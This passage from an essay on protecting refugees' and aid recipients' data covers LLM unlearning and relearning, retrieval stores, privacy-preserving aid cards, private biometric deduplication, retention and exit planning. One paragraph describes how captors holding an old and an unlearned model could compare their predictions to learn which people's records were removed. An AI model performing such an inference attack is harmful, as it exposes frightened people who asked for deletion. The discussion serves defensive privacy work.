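A harder problem is that further training, which an agency may do every month, can bring back what was removed. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget ten invented authors and then trained it a little more on harmless data. Training on questions in the same form as the forgotten ones, but about different authors, brought the names back much more readily than training on questions about the same ten authors' birthplaces or jobs, which did little. Case notes nearly all have the same form, so an agency that removed one family in March and trained on new families' notes in April could restore the first family without noticing. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the text to be forgotten in many different ways before unlearning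 it largely prevented this.

Unlearning methods are improving, but their initial results are unreliable. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that seemed to forget best produced models that recovered the most after further training. The most encouraging result is in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), where the best method produced a model that stayed close to one retrained without the data, even after the researchers trained it again on a tenth of what it had forgotten.

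None of these methods changes a copy that somebody has already taken. Unlearning can even make things worse if soldiers have the old version of the model and then get the new one too. Comparing how well the two versions predict each note would show them which notes the agency had removed, and the people who ask for removal are probably among the most frightened.

### Retraining, or keeping facts out of the weights

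Retraining a model without a person's notes removes their influence, which unlearning only approximates. *LACUNA* (2026) calls retraining the most straightforward solution but rules it out for large language models because of the cost. Retraining is much easier for an agency that has fine-tuned a public model on a few thousand notes, because it has to repeat only the fine-tuning. The agency deletes the woman's notes from the training file, starts again from the public model, and deletes every old version, including checkpoints and backups. It must therefore keep the training file, which is another copy of the notes that someone could seize. It must also find the notes in which relatives mention her.

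The alternative is to leave personal details out of training and keep them in a retrieval store. The model learns how to answer, such as which language and tone to use, and looks up the facts. This also fits Ramesh and colleagues' evidence that private training makes a model bad at learning facts.

| What happens | Personal details in the weights | Personal details in a retrieval store |
|---|---|---|
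| Someone copies only the model | He can try to extract details for as long as he likes | The model contains none of them |
| Someone captures the whole working system | He gets fragments and invented details from the model | He can search and read every note |
| A woman asks the agency to delete her notes | The agency retrains and replaces every copy of the model | The agency erases the passages, their embeddings and the backups |
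| The agency installs the assistant in 20 field offices | Every office holds the memorized details | Offices can query one store from a distance |

The second row is an argument against the store. But an agency that fine-tunes on its case notes usually keeps the notes as well, so it runs both risks. Leaving the notes out of training removes the risk from the model, and the risk from the store ends when the agency deletes the notes from it.

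The agency still needs some conversations to teach the model tone and dialect. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes differentially private methods the agency could use to generate artificial conversations from real notes, though a small agency may have too few notes for this to work well. It could also ask caseworkers to write a few hundred imaginary conversations. People inventing cases tend to borrow from ones they remember, so a colleague who knows the real families should read the conversations before the agency uses them.

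## Keeping less and planning for loss of control

Keeping clients' details out of a model does not protect the case files, ration lists and fingerprints that an agency stores elsewhere. Anyone who seizes an agency's data cannot read a record the agency never kept, and an agency can provide some kinds of aid without keeping one.

### Records that stay with the person

The ICRC (2019) took this approach in its biometrics policy. Staff may use biometrics to check who is collecting aid only if the person holds the template, for example on a card, and the ICRC keeps no database. It doesn't need one because a scanner at the distribution point can verify the person by comparing their finger with the template on their card. Before using biometrics, staff must establish that they could not do the job another way, and they must serve anyone who refuses.

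The policy's annex ranks types of biometric by risk. Faces and irises are in the highest-risk group because they are easy to compare with other collections or can reveal other information about a person. UNHCR's iris scans are in this group. Palm veins rank as the lowest risk because few other organisations collect them.

A card can't show whether its owner has a second one. According to Swissinfo's *Biometrics in humanitarian action*, the ICRC accepted this limitation mainly because no available technology protected biometrics in every use. Hayes and Marelli (2023), who helped draft the ICRC's policy, say it rules out central databases only "in the short term".

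*Not Yet Another Digital ID* (Wang, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) describes a card system, designed with the ICRC, that covers the whole aid distribution process. Most ICRC distributions ran on paper at the time, and anyone who takes a paper list gets every name on it.

In the card system, a household first registers, and local people such as village elders help confirm that it qualifies. The registration officer loads the household's entitlement, say five bags of rice a month, onto a smart card, along with a random number that the agency can use to cancel the card. The card also generates a secret number, which other family members' cards copy.

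At the distribution point, the station sends the card the current month and a list of cancelled numbers. If the card is still valid, it computes a tag:

tag = F(household secret, month)

F is a function whose output looks random to anyone without the secret. All the household's cards produce the same tag in the same month, so the station can tell if someone in the household has already collected the rice. The next month's tag looks unrelated. The card also sends the entitlement with a digital signature, so the station can check that the card is genuine.

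Soldiers who seize the station's log learn how many households collected rice in May and how much they took in total, but not which households. They also can't follow a household from May to June, unless its entitlement is so unusual that it stands out. An auditor can still check the total against the warehouse. On a real smart card, the exchange took less than five seconds with 512 cancelled cards on the list.

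The registration office is the weak point because it keeps a list linking each household to its cancellation number, which it needs to cancel lost cards. Anyone who captures that list can see which households get aid. The agency could keep the list in another country and have field staff send cancellation requests there.

Distribution points also have to exchange tags, or a household could collect at several of them. All the cards contain the same signing key, so someone who broke into one could forge entitlements, though this would expose nobody's identity. A smartphone version avoids the shared key. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no version helps a family when soldiers force it to hand over its rice. Anyone who finds a card at a checkpoint can also still tell that its owner receives aid.

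*A Low-Cost Privacy-Preserving Digital Wallet for Humanitarian Aid Distribution* (2024) adapts the idea to aid that people spend with vendors. A family's cards can't communicate directly, so they update their shared balance through the vendors' devices without revealing who is buying.

### Finding duplicates without a readable database

*Janus* (EdalatNejad, Lueks and colleagues, 2023) addresses how to find people who register twice, a problem that cards leave open. Its system returns only a yes or no on whether the person at the desk is already registered. It has three versions, and the easiest to understand splits each template in two.

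Suppose an iris template is 1011, though real ones have thousands of bits. The registration station draws random bits, say 0110, and compares the two rows, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ, which gives 1101. The station keeps 0110, sends 1101 to headquarters and deletes the original. Comparing 0110 and 1101 in the same way gives back 1011, but either row alone looks random and fits every possible template equally well.

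When a new woman comes to register:

1. The station scans her irises.
2. The station and headquarters begin a joint calculation that lets two computers get a result without seeing each other's data. The station enters the new scan and its halves of the stored templates, and headquarters enters the other halves.
3. Inside the calculation, the halves recombine, and the software counts how many bits of each template differ from the new scan and compares the count with a threshold.
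4. The station receives a yes or a no, but not which record matched or how closely. Headquarters learns nothing.
5. If the answer is no, the station splits her template, stores its half and deletes the scan.

Both sides periodically scramble their halves with the same fresh random numbers, so a thief who copied halves from the station in January can't combine them with halves stolen from headquarters in June.

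Scanning one iris would be too unreliable for this. With one false match per 10,000 comparisons, a system with 10,000 people registered would wrongly turn away 63% of newcomers. EdalatNejad and colleagues therefore require both irises to match. If errors in the two eyes are independent, a false match happens once in 100 million comparisons, and the system wrongly turns away about one newcomer in 10,000. They measured speed with random data, not real scans, so their work doesn't show how often the system would err in a refugee camp.

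The table gives the cost of one check. The figures for the first two versions assume two irises per person.

| Version | What a captured station holds | People on file | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split templates | Random-looking halves | 1,000 | 39 seconds | 0.93 GiB |
| Encrypted templates, with the key at headquarters | Encrypted templates | 8,000 | 40 seconds | 56 MiB |
| Templates inside a secure chip | Templates that the chip should keep secret | 8,000 | Under 0.05 seconds | Under 1 KiB |

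The amount of data exchanged grows with the register, so enrolling 1,000 people with split templates would take roughly 500 gigabytes in total, which is hard to imagine over a field office's connection. EdalatNejad and colleagues recommend encrypted templates for large programmes. The secure chip requires far less data exchange, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips. Bloemen, Kales and colleagues (2024) have since announced a method for private iris checks that is more than 1,000 times faster than Janus. A prototype combining the duplicate check with the distribution cards was still only an idea when idw, a German science news service, reported on the research.

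Soldiers who seize the station get no usable templates. But as long as headquarters keeps answering, they can scan a prisoner and learn whether he is registered, which is what the Taliban wanted to know about the former commander. Headquarters can stop this by refusing further queries once it knows about the seizure. The security proof also assumes that both sides follow the procedure, but a captor could rewrite the station's software so that it doesn't. Janus protects only the templates, so if the office keeps a ration list with names, the soldiers can still read it.

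### How long a deleted record survives

An agency that has to keep readable records can limit how long it keeps them. The ICRC's policy links each retention period for biometrics to a specific purpose and allows an extension if staff still need the data. It bans archiving except under an agreement in which the ICRC acts as a neutral intermediary and the people concerned have consented.

A written retention period covers only the original record. If an agency deletes case notes after 12 months, for example, copies of a note may remain after the original is deleted.

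| Copy | Made in month | Kept for | Gone by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original note | 0 | 12 months | 12 |
| Last backup that includes it | 12 | 3 months | 15 |
| Copy sent to a partner | 6 | 12 months | 18 |
| Training file | 11 | Until the next training, a year later | 23 |
| Fine-tuned model | 11 | 12 months in use, then 6 as a spare | 29 |

The last copy of the note disappears on the latest date in the right-hand column, so the note lasts 29 months despite the 12-month rule. Deleting the old model as soon as a new one replaces it would cut that to 23 months, and leaving real notes out of training would cut it to 18. Deleting originals after ten months would also keep this note out of the training file and the model, but it wouldn't keep out a note written shortly before training.

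If a server fails and technicians restore last month's backup, every note deleted since then returns. The agency therefore needs a list of deletions to repeat after each restoration. The list should contain record numbers and no names, since names would show whose data the agency was asked to remove.

The ICRC's policy requires a contract under which partners delete biometric data as soon as it has served its purpose, and a procedure for verifying the deletion. Verification is hard because an empty folder doesn't prove that no other copies exist. One useful test is to add an invented client with a unique phone number to the register, delete her on schedule, and then search for her in the backups, the partner's system and the AI assistant. She should appear in as many notes as a frequent visitor, because AI models rarely reproduce details that appear only once in their training data.

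### What the rules require of AI systems

Aid organisations disagree about retention. The ICRC bans most archiving of biometrics, but UNHCR's 2015 data protection policy treated individual case files as permanent records. OCHA's 2021 guidelines on data responsibility advise offices to keep sensitive data only as long as necessary. They also cover data that names nobody, such as the locations of medical facilities in a war.

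These three texts predate the AI assistants that aid workers now use, and none contains a rule on fine-tuning or prompt logs. The ICRC's biometrics policy is the easiest to extend. It allows a new use of biometric data only if the use is humanitarian, compatible with the original purpose and approved by the data protection office. Applied to case notes, that rule would stop an engineer from fine-tuning a model on them just because they were available. The rule on verified deletion, if applied to suppliers, would mean that a company has not finished deleting the notes while it still has a model trained on them.

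The ICRC (2026) now also tells its delegations to assess data protection risks before choosing any outside company that will process personal data. This includes companies that receive prompts containing case notes. The guidance covers only the tools that a delegation chooses, so it does little about a caseworker who pastes a note into a personal account.

Logs are harder to regulate because both keeping and deleting them protect people. The biometrics policy requires a log of every use of the data, and after a raid this log could show whom the captors had searched for. But a log of full prompts is another copy of the case notes. An agency could log only the account, time and record number, send this log abroad at once, and delete the prompt text.

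### Preparing for a sudden exit

There was no plan to delete the records in the Afghan army's payroll system if the Taliban won. An exit plan sets out in advance who does what when an office is about to fall. The table shows how well the usual measures would hold up if soldiers took the building, staff faced threats, or time ran short.

| Measure | Soldiers take the building | Soldiers threaten staff | There is no time |
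|---|---|---|---|
| Keys held abroad | The disks are unreadable, unless a running server has the key in its memory | Local staff cannot unlock the files | Works even if nobody acts |
| Revoked accounts | Stops new downloads but leaves files already on laptops | A surrendered password soon stops working | Depends on how fast headquarters hears |
| Remote erasure | Fails if the soldiers disconnect the device | Local staff cannot prevent it | Takes minutes if the device is online |
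| A named person who may order destruction | Useful only before the soldiers arrive | Works if that person is abroad | Saves hours of asking for permission |
| Drills | Uncover forgotten laptops and paper files | Show which secrets local staff still hold | Measure how long the plan takes |

Holding keys abroad is the strongest of these because it doesn't require anyone to act under pressure. It also makes destruction fast. Overwriting a one-terabyte disk at 150 megabytes a second takes nearly two hours, but erasing the short key that unlocks it takes an instant. Every copy locked with that key then becomes unreadable, including any the staff forgot.

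The drawback is that the office stops working when its internet connection fails, which is common in wars. As a compromise, headquarters could issue each laptop a key that expires after a day. Anyone who seized the laptop would then have at most a day's access to its files, and the office could keep working through a short outage. The American military faced the same choice with the HIIDE and preferred a device that always worked.

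Keys held abroad protect files better than they protect people, because soldiers may not believe a clerk who truthfully says he can't open a file, and may hurt him. The agency can reduce this danger by making the arrangement widely known before a crisis. The soldiers could also threaten any relatives the keyholder has in the country, so it is safer to split the key between two people in different places, as Janus splits a template.

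The person who orders the files destroyed should be outside the building, because the new authorities may treat destroying them as proof of spying. A written trigger, such as losing contact with the office for six hours, would make the decision easier.

Sometimes another organisation can take over the records. The ICRC's policy lets it temporarily run another agency's biometric system if that agency has to stop work and people would otherwise lose aid. The ICRC then has six months to assess the risks and propose how to bring the system into line with its own rules. Aid continues, but the database still exists, and an armed group that drove out the first agency may press the ICRC to hand it over.

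The plan should also provide for the lists that an evacuation creates, such as the unsecured online forms that volunteers used in Kabul.

### Encrypted copies may become readable

Destroying a key protects data only as long as nobody can break the encryption. A thief who can't read a file today can keep it in case the encryption is broken later. Because biometrics don't change, EdalatNejad and colleagues set out to protect templates for at least 20 to 30 years.

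On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a patch cannot remove them. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

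The announcement doesn't show that anyone can read a stolen refugee register, or that a particular register used the affected methods. Still, holders can't assume that a file they encrypted years ago will stay secret for decades. An agency can re-encrypt its own files under the new standards, but not a copy that somebody has already taken. Keeping less data is therefore the only protection that works in advance against such a theft.

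The new standards could also turn out to have flaws. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found in July with one of the company's models, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack exposed no files, because HAWK signs messages rather than encrypting them and no system in use was affected, but it shows that a scheme meant to outlast today's cryptography can be weakened early.

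Split templates have an advantage here, because a single half is random and no advance in mathematics can make it readable. But the halves sent to headquarters travel over an encrypted connection, and someone who recorded that traffic, later broke the encryption and also captured the station could reassemble the templates. The connection therefore needs the new standards as much as the files do.

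### The case against deletion

This favours keeping fewer records, but people also suffer when records disappear. The ICRC was still looking for more than 400,000 missing people at the end of 2025, and some families find each other only after three decades. If the ICRC deleted tracing files after ten years, it could never match a mother's old request with a son who registers in year 20. The Rohingya lists also had a protective use, since Myanmar has now acknowledged that more than 300,000 of the people on them once lived there.

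The strongest example comes from Britain, where the Ministry of Defence refused resettlement to many former members of the Triples, the Afghan special units that had fought beside British special forces. James Heappey, then armed forces minister, told the Commons that the ministry held no employment records for Afghan special forces and that there was "simply no way to determine who did or did not serve" in the units. In Lighthouse Reports' *Great British Betrayal*, former members of the SAS, a British special forces regiment, said that Britain had paid the Triples directly and recorded every payment.

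The government announced a review in February 2024. That October, Luke Pollard, armed forces minister in the government elected in July, said poor record-keeping had led to wrong refusals, according to SOFX's *UK Government to Allow Afghan Special Forces Soldiers to Resettle* (2024). By May 2025, the review had overturned about 30% of the decisions in its first phase, and officials were still analysing payment records (Hansard, 2025). *Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy*, the terms of reference for the second phase, explains that this analysis had shown more people qualified, even though they had not been direct employees. When the review ended in March 2026, it had overturned 884 refusals (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

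The payment records don't account for all 884, since the review also corrected inconsistent decisions, and the government hasn't published how many cases each kind of evidence decided. But if Britain had destroyed the records in 2021 to protect the men named in them, some of those men would probably still be in Afghanistan with no way to prove their service. They could hardly have kept the proof themselves, because a pay slip from a British unit would have incriminated them at a Taliban checkpoint.

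Harm from deletion is also as hard to see as harm from a leak. A man whom Britain refuses because a record no longer exists will never learn that the record could have helped him. Deletion is permanent, so an official who wipes a payroll because of a false alarm may leave thousands of families without income.

These are good reasons to keep records, but weaker reasons to keep them in the field. The British payment records were in British hands, out of the Taliban's reach. An agency with a complete copy abroad can destroy a local one early, and it loses a few days' work if the alarm proves false. Records kept abroad can still leak, as the spreadsheet of Afghan applicants did from the ministry in Britain.

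The holder can also store the fields separately. To prove a man's service, Britain needs his name, his father's name, his unit and his dates of payment, but not his current address or phone number, which would most help the Taliban find him. An agency could keep a small file of proof for decades in a system with no connection to email, and delete contact details as soon as a case closes. Tracing is the exception, because the ICRC must be able to reach the mother when it finds her son.

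Finally, the records have to be findable. Britain had the evidence while a minister told Parliament that no employment records existed. Without a list of its files, an organisation cannot use them to help people or be sure it has deleted them all.

### What legal protection can do

The ICRC has an unusual legal advantage. EdalatNejad and colleagues note that its right not to disclose confidential information makes it immune from subpoenas and other demands for data. Its biometrics policy requires contractors to agree that the data stays under the ICRC's control and immunities, and to consult the ICRC before responding to an authority's request. The policy also requires these guarantees to be workable in practice. An ordinary account with an AI company would probably not meet that requirement, because OpenAI had to obey a court order to preserve chat logs.

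The policy also limits when the ICRC can give biometrics to an authority. The transfer must be in someone's vital interest and help the authority meet a humanitarian obligation. The person must know about it and not object, an impact assessment must find no overriding risk, and the recipient must promise in writing to use the data only for the stated purpose. Most of the Rohingya whom Human Rights Watch interviewed said that nobody had told them about sharing data with Myanmar, so by their account the transfer would not have met these conditions. The written promise is the weakest condition, because Myanmar's elected government could have signed one in 2018 and the army that overthrew it in 2021 would still have had the data.

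A state that fears invasion can store copies of its data in another country. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives the site protection like an embassy's. An invader who took Tallinn would not get the Luxembourg copy, and the government could keep paying pensions from abroad. The arrangement relies on Luxembourg staying safe and honest, and it does not protect the servers left in Tallinn.

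Legal protections such as immunity work against courts, police and governments that follow the law, but they don't help once armed men are in the server room. The Houthis took the UN's servers in Yemen despite its immunity. The law can still influence a party that wants recognition or fears prosecution, and it gives a contractor or a friendly government a reason to refuse a demand. A country's own courts may also block a request from its security services.

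The ICRC has also proposed a digital emblem, a marker that would identify protected computer systems as a red cross identifies a hospital. Malicious software could be written to check for the marker and leave those systems alone, which would help with attacks that spread to hospitals and aid agencies by accident. It would not have stopped the people who broke into the tracing files, because they wrote code to run only on the Red Cross's servers. The emblem could even help such attackers find the servers they want, much as the list of Syrian clinics may have helped the air forces that bombed them. An agency facing such an enemy might be safer not using the emblem.
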